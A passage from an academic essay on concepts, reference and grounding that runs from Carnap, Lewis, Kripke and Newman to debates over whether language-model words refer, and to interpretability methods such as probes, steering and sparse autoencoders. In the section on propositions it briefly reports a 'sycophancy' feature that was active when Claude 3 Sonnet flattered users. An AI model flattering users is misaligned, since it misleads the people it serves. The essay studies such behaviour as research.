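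Hempel and Quine called the idea ingenious but saw no point in the distinction, because scientists can revise either sentence. Psillos replies that Carnap never thought truths of meaning were unrevisable. Carnap drew the distinction within one theory, and expected scientists to redraw it when they replaced that theory with a radically different one. This reading of Carnap seems right. But his method needs a theory that somebody has written out, with its new terms marked. A language model learns "whale", "gill" and "mammal" together, and nothing in its training marks which terms are old and which are new.

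Even for a written theory, the separation is only partial. Chemists once thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. A modern chemist can accept the Carnap sentence for "phlogiston" and reject the Ramsey sentence, and so understand the word without believing that phlogiston exists. But the Carnap sentence contains the whole theory of phlogiston, and a different theory would have a different Carnap sentence. On this account, having a concept requires grasping what the theory that introduced it says, but not believing it. Carnap noted that to report yesterday's temperature in Santa Barbara without using the word "temperature", a speaker would have to recite the Ramsey sentence of the entire theory in which the word occurs.

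### What happens when the theory is wrong

Lewis changed Carnap's account in one respect by holding that the new terms name something only if exactly one set of things fits the theory. If two different trios fit the detective's story, "X" names nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. If no trio fits, "X" again names nothing, like "the moon of Venus", because Venus has no moons. Carnap preferred to leave the meaning looser so that physicists could narrow it later by adding new laws.

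Scientific theories are rarely exactly right, so a strict version of Lewis's rule would leave most scientific terms naming nothing. Suppose the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17, but the real time was 11:37. His story is then true of nobody, but "Y" still seems to name the person who set the bomb. Lewis therefore let the terms name whatever comes nearest to fitting the theory, provided it comes near enough. He admitted that nearness is hard to analyse.

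Lewis was less sure what happens to the meaning of a theory's terms when scientists revise the theory. If the current version always defines the terms, every small correction changes their meaning, and two physicists who disagree about the exact value of a constant mean different things by "electron". If the original version defines them permanently, their meanings don't change, but a historian of physics then knows more than a working physicist about what "electron" means. Lewis thought each position "defensible at some cost" and hoped the truth lay somewhere between them.

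On the second position, a concept survives considerable change in the theory. Suppose "whale" had entered English as part of a small theory on which whales are fish with lungs and blubber that spout. Nothing fits that theory exactly, but whales fit it better than anything else does, so the word would have named them all along. If the theory had also given them feathers and nests, it is unclear whether anything would have fit well enough for the word to name it.

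### Where the old words get their meaning

Lewis assumes that people already understand the O-terms and doesn't explain how. These terms can't all have come from earlier theories, because the first theory needed old words too. In his lecture, Carnap said briefly that we learn words like "red" by imitating how other people apply them.

Quine developed this thought in *Word and Object* (1960). He calls a sentence an observation sentence if speakers of the language will agree to it or reject it on the spot, going only by what is in front of them. "Rabbit", said as something furry runs past, is a good example. "Bachelor" is a poor one, because two people looking at the same man will give different answers if only one of them knows he is married. So "bachelor", the standard example of a word with a clear definition, has almost no direct tie to observation.

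Quine did not think observation settles what a word refers to. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its attached parts, and people would say "Rabbit" in the same scenes whether the word referred to the whole animal or to those parts. Observation connects a whole sentence to a kind of scene but leaves open what the sentence's individual words refer to.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition would lead to more characters and never to a horse or a river. Harnad proposed that a learner first acquires some basic names by learning to sort things by how they look, sound or feel, and then builds other words from those names. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes",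 and then pick out the first zebra they see. In this example, the learner grounds "horse" and "stripes" in perception, then combines them to form "zebra", which is a small piece of theory construction.

### Referring to something while being wrong about it

Causal theories of reference require much less of the speaker. Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, argued for one in lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*. The only thing many people believe about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that an unknown man called Schmidt really found the proof, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript after Schmidt's death. It seems clear that these people would still be talking about Gödel, and saying something false about him. If "Gödel" meant "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", they would be talking about Schmidt instead.

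Kripke held that the name refers to Gödel because of a chain of speakers, each of whom learned it from another, going back to the people who first gave it to him. He added that each speaker has to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has started a new chain.

Hilary Putnam extended the idea to kinds of thing. His Twin Earth is a planet exactly like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts about what they both called "water" and drawn the same inferences. Yet Putnam held that the first man's word referred to H₂O and the second man's to XYZ.

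If a concept's identity depends only on what it refers to, these examples strongly support separability in identity, because reference survives almost any error. Ruth can think that whales are fish with gills and still be thinking about whales. It is less clear that reference is possible without any theory. Whoever first pointed at a whale and named it was also pointing at a mammal, an animal and a large grey surface. The philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny called this the qua problem. Something has to make the name refer to a kind of animal, and the obvious candidate is the speaker's rough idea of what sort of thing was being named.

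### Why structure may not be enough

The mathematician Max Newman showed why the roles of words can't fix everything without grounding. He was responding to Bertrand Russell, who came close to the opposite view in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), where he argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) explains structure with a map of a group of people, which has a dot for each person and a line between any two who are acquainted. The map has the same structure as the group, although its dots are joined by lines rather than by acquaintance.

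Suppose all we know about four unseen things is that some relation arranges them in a ring, as when A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A. Newman argued that we then know only that there are four of them. If we number any four pebbles, we can list the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1. That list counts as a relation on Russell's own definition, and it arranges the pebbles in a ring. We can produce any other structure the same way, provided there are enough things.

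Newman argued that even if a list of pairs isn't a real relation, real relations are nearly as easy to find. If the things have labels from two alphabets, for instance, "has a label from a different alphabet" is a real relation, though a trivial one. Russell would have to say that he meant an important relation, but he could not compare the importance of relations when he claimed to know only their pattern. He conceded in a letter that he was "somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point for myself". He added that he had always assumed that at least one relation we perceive also holds among unperceived events, which amounts to grounding one term.

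Demopoulos and Friedman apply the objection to Ramsey sentences in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. Suppose the old terms describe only what we can observe and variables replace all the others. If the theory is consistent and its observable predictions are true, its Ramsey sentence must be true as long as the world contains the right number of things. The Ramsey sentence of atomic theory, which was supposed to carry the theory's whole factual content, would then say very little about atoms.

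Lewis is in a better position because his old terms can also apply to unobserved things. If "bigger than" keeps its usual meaning when we talk about atoms, an arbitrary list of pairs can't count as that relation. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis warns that anyone who allows only observational vocabulary should expect this kind of trouble.

*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* argues that Russell's claim reduces to a claim about the number of objects only if knowing a structure means knowing merely that some relations or other exist. If we know the actual pattern of relations between objects, our knowledge is far from trivial, and we lack only the identity of the objects. We may still be missing a lot, as a tiny language shows. Suppose a world contains only a whale, a squid and a gull. The gull is the only one that flies, and the whale eats the squid. Now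 suppose every word's reference shifts from whale to squid, from squid to gull and from gull to whale.

| Word | Ordinary reference | Shifted reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Moby" | the whale | the squid |
| "Sid" | the squid | the gull |
| "Gail" | the gull | the whale |
| "flies" | true of the gull | true of the whale |
| "eats" | holds from the whale to the squid | holds from the squid to the gull |

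"Gail flies" is true on both readings. On the shifted one, "Gail" names the whale and "flies" is true of the whale. "Moby eats Sid" also stays true, and "Sid flies" stays false. Because the names and predicates shift together, every sentence of the language keeps its truth value, including those with "not", "all" and "some". Somebody who knew exactly which sentences were true could not tell from them that "Moby" names the whale.

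Grounding one word changes this. If "eats" keeps its ordinary reference, "Moby eats Sid" can be true only if Moby is the whale and Sid is the squid. If the three names belong to three different animals, Gail must be the gull. One grounded word and a few true sentences have fixed all the rest, much as Lewis's old terms fix his new ones. The choice of word matters, because grounding only "flies" would identify Gail but not settle which of the other two is Moby.

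Adding sentences about grounding does not have the same effect as grounding a word. Suppose we add the sentence "Whales cause people to say 'Moby'". An interpretation that shifts what the other words refer to can also shift what "cause" refers to and keep the sentence true. Putnam later used this argument against causal theories of reference. Lewis and others answered that the causal connection has to exist, but nobody has to describe it. That seems right to me, and it matters for language models because a model trained on thousands of descriptions of how children learn "whale" has only received more text.

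### Keeping both role and reference

Two-factor theorists say that a word's meaning includes both its conceptual role and its reference, because either can vary while the other stays the same. In Twin Earth, two speakers use "water" in the same role but refer to different liquids. Ancient astronomers had one name for a bright star seen in the evening and another for one seen in the morning. They drew different inferences with each name, though both referred to Venus.

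Block takes a view of this kind when he divides meaning into wide and narrow. A word can keep its reference through a change of theory while its conceptual role changes, so its reference is separable in identity from the theory but its conceptual role is not.

Fodor and Lepore's question about what links the two factors is still a problem. Lewis's account suggests that the role and some grounded words together pick out the referent. But in Kripke's example, the role that many people give to "Gödel" would pick out Schmidt. If Kripke is right that the referent comes from the history of the name, a name's role can fit one person while the name refers to another.

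### Do a language model's words refer?

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller started the current debate in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but it has never seen the things the messages are about, so it can't help when the other person is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

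The story contains a prediction about performance and a claim about grounding, and only the second has held up well. The prediction looks poor because language models do give sensible advice about situations they have never been in. The claim about grounding doesn't depend on performance, because the octopus could give excellent advice about sticks and we could still wonder whether its word "stick" was about sticks.

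Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, restates that claim as an argument from ambiguity. He imagines two communities in such different worlds that they have no concepts in common. By coincidence, they have the same number of concepts, the same vocabulary, and the same probabilities of each word following any context. A language model trained on the first community's text would be identical to one trained on the second's. Nissani infers that nothing in the model determines which community's concepts its words express, and that the words therefore have no meaning for it.

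This argument is close to the shifted reading of "Moby", but it uses a second world instead of a second interpretation. It requires that such a coincidence be possible across a whole language, which is a large assumption. Even if it is possible, the conclusion doesn't follow for anyone who accepts Twin Earth. Nothing inside the man on Earth in 1750 determined whether his word referred to H₂O or XYZ, but it referred to H₂O because that was the liquid around him. Likewise, the text that trained an actual model came from only one of the two communities. Nissani also assumes that a model learns only word probabilities and no concepts. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether that is true.

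Some defenders of language models explain meaning without reference. According to Millière and Buckner, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that models learn the conceptual roles of words, and that these roles give words their meaning. They point out that "justice" has no clear referent and "perpetual motion machine" has none at all, yet both are meaningful. Text written by people who use these concepts contains plenty of evidence about how the concepts are related.

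A conceptual role may be too abstract to amount to a meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use the word "and" as their example. "A and B" is true just when A is true and B is true. An electrical circuit can have the same pattern, with high voltage in place of true and low voltage in place of false, but the circuit doesn't mean "and". They conclude that the pattern amounts to conjunction only if whatever stands in for A and B can already be true or false. Block's version of conceptual role had an answer to this kind of worry, because it included links to perception and action. Millière and Buckner note that language models have neither link in any straightforward sense, though this is truer of a text-only model than of one that also takes in images or operates other software.

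### Borrowed reference and the question of intentions

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) rely on Kripke instead. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, so she refers to him without having any true beliefs about him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model can do the same, because the texts it learns from are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

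If this is right, a model trained on books from before 1758 and one trained on modern encyclopaedias both refer to whales when they write "whale". One could establish this from the history of the texts, without asking either model whether whales have gills.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the story about Lucy but deny that it applies to language models. Kripke's chain requires each speaker to intend to keep using the name in the same way, and they argue that language models have no such intentions. They think intentions matter for meaning in general. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her sentence is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depending on which she has in mind. If she has the animal in mind, the sentence is about an animal even if everyone else can see that the thing in the window is a cricket bat. They think that if nobody has anything in mind, the sentence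 has neither meaning.

They argue that models lack intentions partly on the grounds that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only of the first step. Millière and Buckner explain that the vector starts out generic and that later layers keep adjusting it based on the surrounding words. The numbers for "bat" can therefore differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket.

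Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that models are trained from start to finish to predict tokens, so any beliefs they have would be about tokens. Millière and Buckner call this sort of inference the redescription fallacy because it treats the goal of training as a full description of what the trained system does. Together, the two replies remove two of the main reasons for being sure that a model has no intentions, though neither proves that it has them.

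Other philosophers have tried to do without the intention. Millière and Buckner describe several proposals:

- Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can stand in for the intention, because engineers build models to carry on the patterns of use in their training text.
- Pepp (2025) drops the requirement altogether, on the grounds that children and people who repeat a name mechanically can pass on its reference.
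- Lederman and Mahowald (2024) compare language models to technologies such as libraries, whose contents get their meaning from the people who wrote them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to the last of these by considering a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because the machine preserves what she wrote, whereas a careless enough handwritten copy would lose it. To test whether a language model preserves meaning, they imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the same sentences as English with wildly different meanings. A model trained on the same texts in English\* would have the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on them in English, so they conclude that a model's outputs depend on statistics and not on meaning.

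The example shows that meaning makes no difference to the weights once the text is fixed. It doesn't show that the outputs are meaningless. A photocopier would also produce the same marks from a page of English\* as from a page of English, and they accept that its copies have meaning. A language model still differs from a photocopier in that it writes new sentences instead of only repeating old ones.

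Any account based on borrowing has more trouble explaining new names. A model can draw a picture with keyboard characters and make up a name for one part of it. No chain of earlier speakers leads back to that part, because it didn't exist until the model drew it. Lederman and Mahowald respond that we may credit a model with an intention to refer if this gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour. Pepp suggests that a more basic ability to have an object in mind might be enough.

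The sceptics need to explain why people learn so much from these systems. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply the meaning themselves, as they might if an ant happened to trace an English sentence in the sand. They call this ersatz meaning. But the ant's sentence would be true only by luck, while a model's answers about train routes are often right because of what people wrote about trains. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) give a better account in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They say that models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by drawing on text that people have already grounded through their own experience. They deny that this amounts to understanding, but borrowed reference doesn't require understanding, as shown by Lucy, who understood hardly anything about Peano.

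The case for borrowed reference seems stronger for familiar words such as "whale" than for names that a model invents, but it concerns only the words a model writes. English speakers have used "whale" for centuries, and the word keeps that history when a model writes it. Nobody has ever used a pattern of activations to refer to whales, and labelling a pattern "whale" does not give it the word's history. If such a pattern is about whales, it needs some other connection to them. Millière and Buckner mention one suggestion, from Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière, that training on human preferences can favour internal states because they track the world correctly.

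## Do interpretability methods detect concepts, beliefs or both?

Methods for reading a network's internal states make different assumptions about what connects a pattern of activations to the thing it represents, such as whales. Some methods identify only which concepts are active, while others recover a whole proposition, such as that Greg is a nurse.

### How the methods work

To build a probe for whales, a researcher collects passages about whales and passages about other things. She runs each one through the language model and records the activations at one layer for one token, for example the last. These form a vector, x. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

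score = w·x + b

Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until passages about whales score above zero and other passages score below zero. If the probe sorts new passages correctly too, the activations carry information about whether a passage is about whales. The weights w also define a direction in activation space, and passages about whales lie further along it than other passages do.

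In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations while the model is running, so that x becomes x + αv, and lets the later layers continue as usual. Beckmann and Queloz describe a well-known example from 2024. Researchers had found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in many languages. They then held this feature at ten times its normal maximum. The model normally answered questions about its physical form by saying it had none, but now it wrote "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Other interventions include deleting a direction and copying activations from one run of a model into another.

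A researcher has to choose a concept before training a probe, but not before training a sparse autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders are useful because networks seem to store more features than they have units. Beckmann and Queloz explain that a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions at nearly right angles to one another. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, though the features then interfere slightly with one another. Each unit contributes to many unrelated features, so it is hard to interpret by itself.

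Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard equations:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first equation turns x into a list f, usually a much longer one, in which most entries are zero. The second rebuilds x approximately by adding up one fixed direction for each active entry. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

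where the first term is the error in the rebuilt activations and the second is a penalty for having too many active entries. Researchers then read the texts that activate each entry most strongly and give it a label. According to Chalmers, the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which only around 100 were active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting.

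### Information and use

Chalmers connects these methods to two ideas about what gives an internal state its content. The first is that a state represents whales if it carries information about them, meaning that it correlates with whales under the relevant conditions, such as those in which the system was trained. Probes rely on this idea. The second, which interventions rely on, is that a state's content depends on its use, meaning its effects on the rest of the system. Training an autoencoder relies on neither idea, since the autoencoder only has to reconstruct the activations. But people label its features by looking at the texts that activate them, which relies on the first idea, and they often check the labels afterwards by steering.

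The two ideas, information and use, correspond to the two sides of the dispute between atomists and holists. Fodor's causal account explains concepts in terms of information, so an atomist could accept a good whale probe as evidence of a whale concept without asking what else the model represents. Theories on which a concept is its conceptual role explain concepts in terms of use. Steering reveals a little of that role by showing that the bridge feature makes the model write about the bridge. To learn more about the role of a whale feature, a researcher would have to test whether amplifying it also makes the model more likely to write that whales breathe air. But that would test the model's theory of whales as much as its concept. Evidence from use is therefore harder to separate from evidence about beliefs than evidence from information is.

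Information alone is weak evidence, however, because almost anything correlates with something. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) makes this point about patterns. Inside a language model, the activations for "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" resemble and differ from one another roughly as the colours do. This match might be a coincidence, as Newman's pebbles suggest, or the activations might match some third thing that happens to resemble the colours. Williams thinks that a match amounts to representation only if the system's use of the match explains its success at some task. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain are active in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to several models of route planning, the rat uses this pattern to find the shortest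 way to a goal, and the plan works because the pattern resembles the layout of the place.

Combining a probe with an intervention gives better evidence. Chalmers describes a small network that researchers trained on moves in the board game Othello and that had never seen English. Using a probe, they could detect from the network's activations whether there was a black tile on a given square, such as e4. When they changed the activations to those for a white tile, the network's moves became more appropriate for a board with a white tile there. The activation pattern carried information about the square and affected the moves appropriately.

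Even with both kinds of evidence, it may be unclear what a feature covers. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is most active for the Golden Gate itself, but it also responds to other bridges. These weaker responses could be errors, or the feature could stand for something broader. The same difficulty arises when a basking shark makes a sailor think "whale". Beckmann and Queloz favour an answer based on training. Training selects an internal state for certain effects, which gives the state a function, so activating it for the wrong thing counts as a mistake. This seems right in principle, but slight activity for other bridges may help to predict words like "cables" and "span", in which case training may have selected the feature for that too.

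### From active concepts to propositions

Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, the search for a system's active concepts, from propositional interpretability, the search for its beliefs and goals. A list of active concepts doesn't show how the concepts combine, so it isn't enough to distinguish *Kill humans* from *Don't kill humans*. It also doesn't show the system's attitude toward what it represents. For example, a system that represents members of some group being refused loans may believe that this often happens, or may have it as a goal.

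Some features are not even concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet had a "sycophancy" feature that was active when the model was flattering the user. But people can flatter without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may just reflect a way of behaving. Other features might stand for whole propositions, but Chalmers thinks an autoencoder could not possibly have an entry for every proposition.

One can go further by training a probe on whole propositions. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) did this for the language models BART and T5, using texts about tiny worlds, such as a set of beakers holding coloured liquids. For each beaker, the researchers wrote out every possible state as a sentence, turned the sentences into activations, and trained a probe to pick the one that matched the model's activations for that beaker. This works only when someone can list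 all the possibilities, and even a modest vocabulary produces too many to list.

Asking a model what it believes is easier, but *Still no lie detector for LLMs* lists unreliable self-reports among the problems with identifying its beliefs. The paper treats whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question, and argues that systems are likely to track the truth in many contexts because doing so helps them achieve other goals.

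### Reading the concepts first and the proposition second

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a method for building propositions from their parts, such as the propositions in the passage "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." The paper uses Tulu-2-13b, a language model with 40 layers and 5,120 activations per token in each layer.

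1. A name probe and a country probe go through the tokens. The country probe has one direction for each country, which is the average activation for that country minus the average for all of them. It assigns a token to the country whose direction fits best, or to none if every fit is poor.
2. The method compares the activations for each country with those for each name to find out which belong together.
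3. It attaches each country to the name that matches best, and so outputs LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

The second step relies on an earlier discovery that the activations for "Alice" are roughly a sum of two vectors, Z = f(Alice) + b(0), where f(Alice) depends on the name and b(0) is a binding vector that marks Alice as belonging to the first pair in the passage. "Laos" has a corresponding binding vector. If researchers swap the binding vectors of Alice and Bob, the model answers that Alice lives in Peru.

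To find the directions in which binding vectors lie, Feng and colleagues first erased the binding by moving both pairs' vectors to their midpoint. The model then gave the right country an average probability of 0.5, no better than chance. Next they nudged the name's activations in a direction x and the country's in a direction y, and measured the average probability of the right answer, F(x, y). If nudging both together raises this probability, x and y are binding directions. The matrix of second derivatives ∇ₓ∇ᵧF shows which pairs of directions do this. Exchanging two names' activations within the best 50 of 5,120 dimensions was enough to swap their countries, and the model otherwise handled the names as before. With random sets of dimensions, the researchers couldn't swap the binding without also swapping the names themselves.

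The intervention changes which propositions the model represents without changing the concepts in them. A researcher can also find that "Laos" is active without knowing who the model represents as living there. So, at least for simple facts in a short passage, a model's concepts can be measured separately from its beliefs about how they combine.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple sentences like those about Alice and Bob, covering occupations and favourite foods as well as countries, and tested them on harder texts that each contained six facts about two people. The probes recovered all six facts for 97% of the simple passages, 55% of short stories and 26% of Spanish translations of the stories. Asking the model directly worked better, at 100%, 93% and 40%. But when the researchers put "Always answer the opposite" in front of the simple passages, direct questioning recovered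 all six facts only 7% of the time, compared with 98% for the probes. The model had evidently represented the passages correctly and then answered wrongly, so the probes were not just detecting its next answer.

However, the method has a serious limit, because it does not detect the verb. It outputs "LivesIn" whenever it matches a country with a name, since in these texts the only fact that involves a country is where someone lives. If a story said that Alice had never lived in Laos, and the country probe detected "Laos", the method would still match it with a name and output that the person lived there. This is the same difficulty that Chalmers raises about killing and not killing. A proposition depends on how its concepts are related as well as which concepts go together, and binding shows only the latter.

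The probes also recover only what a passage states about invented people. A model can represent Alice as living in Laos for the length of a story without having any standing belief about her. Whether it believes that whales are mammals depends on its weights, and a probe on the activations for one passage can't settle that by itself.

### Whether a concept has one place in a network

All this assumes that a concept occupies some definite part of the activation space. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, found an early reason to doubt this. They turned some of Fodor's requirements for concepts into tests for image networks, which had to sort pictures into 18 classes, each combining a layout, a shape and a kind of outline. The networks responded to the right visual properties, represented "horizontal" in the same way across different classes, and could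 lose one concept without losing the others. But Fodor also thought that concepts are causes, so deleting "horizontal" from a network's activations should have reduced its accuracy on layout to chance. The networks failed this test.

Lovering and Pavlick had deleted only the most prominent direction for each concept, so the information may have survived elsewhere. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, provide a way to check. Given a concept subspace, they train new probes on the part of the activations inside it and on the part outside it, which yields four measures:

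- Retention is how accurately a probe can read the concept inside the subspace.
- Leakage is how accurately a probe can still read it outside.
- Purity is how badly a probe does at reading some other concept inside.
- Interference is how badly a probe does at reading that other concept outside, once the subspace has been removed.

A well-contained concept has high retention and low leakage. It is disentangled from another concept if purity is high and interference is low.

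They applied this to BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words, using biographies of people in 28 professions. Two methods found different subspaces for gender, and either subspace was enough to read a person's gender, with a retention of 99.3%. Leakage was 98.7% for the subspace from an ordinary probe, so deleting it would have removed hardly any information about gender. The subspace from LEACE, a method designed for erasing concepts, reduced leakage to 58.6%, not far above the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender.

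The same information can evidently be in more than one place in the network, so the measured shape of one subspace that contains it, or its angle to another subspace, may reflect the researcher's choice of method as well as the network. The duplication doesn't show that BERT lacks a concept of gender or that it has two.

Gender could be read to some extent from the profession subspace, although profession could not be read from the gender subspace. A probe on the LEACE profession subspace got gender right about 73% of the time. It is hard to say whether BERT's concept of a nurse therefore includes a belief that nurses are usually women. More women than men are nurses, so anyone who knew only people's professions could guess their gender better than chance. Naowarat and colleagues note that no subspace can fully separate two concepts that are themselves entangled.

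HuBERT, a speech network, is a more extreme case. Naowarat and colleagues tried to isolate the concept of who is speaking from the concept of which speech sound they are making. A subspace of 40 dimensions, based on 40 speakers, worked poorly for new speakers. Using 1,172 speakers and 700 of the network's 768 dimensions raised retention to 79.0% and cut leakage to 3.7%. But a probe could then read the speech sounds from the same subspace with about 86% accuracy, because the subspace contained the speaker concept only by including most of the network's other information.

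### Features that change with the size of the autoencoder

An autoencoder might avoid these problems if it found a network's own basic units. Leask and colleagues tested this on two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one then rebuilt the activations better. Some features did help, so the smaller autoencoder had missed something. In one autoencoder with 1,536 features, 657 of them, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no near match in an autoencoder half the size.

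Larger autoencoders also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could use six features and activate two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. A larger one could use nine features, one for each combination, and activate only "blue square". Training penalises active features, so it favours the nine-feature solution, although the combined features contain no new information.

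To test whether features can be split into simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a first one that had 49,152 features. The second autoencoder broke many of these directions into recognisable parts. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the decomposition is far from complete, but it shows that a feature with a single label can have several parts.

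The Einstein example also suggests that autoencoders don't separate concepts from beliefs. People believe that Einstein was a famous scientist, and on Kripke's view they could be wrong about this and still refer to him. Yet the parts of the Einstein feature include science and fame. Someone who thinks that concepts are conceptual roles would expect this. An atomist would say that the feature mixes the concept of Einstein with some of what the model has learned about him and, apparently, with how his name is spelled. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose whatever size of autoencoder suits their task. This is sensible for engineering, but it means researchers can't use an autoencoder to settle which view of concepts is right.

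### What word statistics can do alone

Researchers have also used probes to support larger claims. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes on the language model Llama-2 that predicted the latitude and longitude of places and the years in which historical figures died. They said they had found "the basic ingredients of a world model". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with a much simpler input, word vectors, which give every word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. No network processes the name of the place, and a name of several words gets the average of their vectors.

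He also used entity vectors, which are built in the same way from the words around links to a particular Wikipedia article, so two towns with the same name get different vectors. The table shows results for about 6,000 places and 4,700 people that were not used to train the probes. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Typical error, places | R², year of death | Typical error, people |
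|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Word statistics alone therefore explain about half the variation, and entity vectors come close to the language models on R². Places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, so their names appear in similar contexts. Guessing that each place lies at its country's average position would give an R² of about 0.96. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the training data, every probe did worse on it than guessing the average would have, though a probe that was reading a map of the world should have done better. With Oceania left out, the Llama-2 probe's typical error in longitude was 148 degrees.

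The same thing happened with claims about inner states. Other researchers had found that activations in 25 language models distinguish sentences about pain from similar sentences that are not about pain. If we pick one sentence of each kind at random, the activations rank the one about pain higher 91% to 100% of the time. Averaged word vectors do so 85% to 88% of the time.

These results undermine the step from "a probe can read this" to "the model has a map". Word statistics are a good candidate for the third thing Williams worried about, since they resemble the world and a model trained on text is bound to pick them up. But the results don't show that language models lack a world model. Measured in kilometres, Llama-2 is much more accurate than the entity vectors, even though the entity vectors had the advantage of already being matched to the place each name meant. After Barenholtz removed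 everything in Llama-2's activations that predicted the country, a new probe could still arrange places within a country moderately well, and word vectors accounted for only part of this. His comparison also doesn't bear on interventions like the one on the Othello network.

Decoding a fact from a language model is not, without further support, evidence that the model believes it. A probe can estimate from fixed word vectors that Lagos is near the equator, even though a table of word vectors has no beliefs. Probes that sort true sentences from false ones face a similar problem, and Barenholtz notes that these probes have failed to generalise in basic ways.

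### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding in a language model, which correspond roughly to concepts, beliefs and theories. A model has conceptual understanding if it represents different appearances of a thing with one feature. An "eye" feature, for example, responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages and also to the colon in ":)". To understand the state of the world, a model must connect features, as when it links Michael Jordan to basketball, and keep track of changes. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that unifies many facts, so that the model no longer has to memorise each one.

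Autoencoders and steering mostly detect concepts. Propositional probes detect facts that the model represents, but only those that a passage states in a fixed form. Causal tracing is meant to detect facts that the model learned in training. It locates the activations that the model needs to complete a sentence like "The Eiffel Tower is in".

A model's tracking of changes looks harder to detect. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes on the language model Llama-3.1-70B after it had read about objects moving between boxes. The activations for the final token did not consistently encode where everything was, so the probes found no single up-to-date record, though the information might be spread over earlier tokens.

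None of these methods reaches the third level by itself. A model may treat all fish as having gills without any feature for that generalisation being active when it reads about a trout. The generalisation may lie in how the weights link "fish" to "gills" for each species. To find it, researchers have to either work out the mechanism, as they have done most fully in small networks trained on arithmetic, or test how a network extends what it has learned to new cases, as the inductive bias probe does.

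Beckmann and Queloz add that a model's more sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside memorised text and crude rules of thumb. A model could contain a general mechanism linking fish to gills and still answer a question about trout by repeating a sentence from its training text. Researchers who want to attribute a theory to a model therefore have to show both that the mechanism exists and that it produces the answers in question.

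## Are word meanings stored apart from facts, and do they change together?

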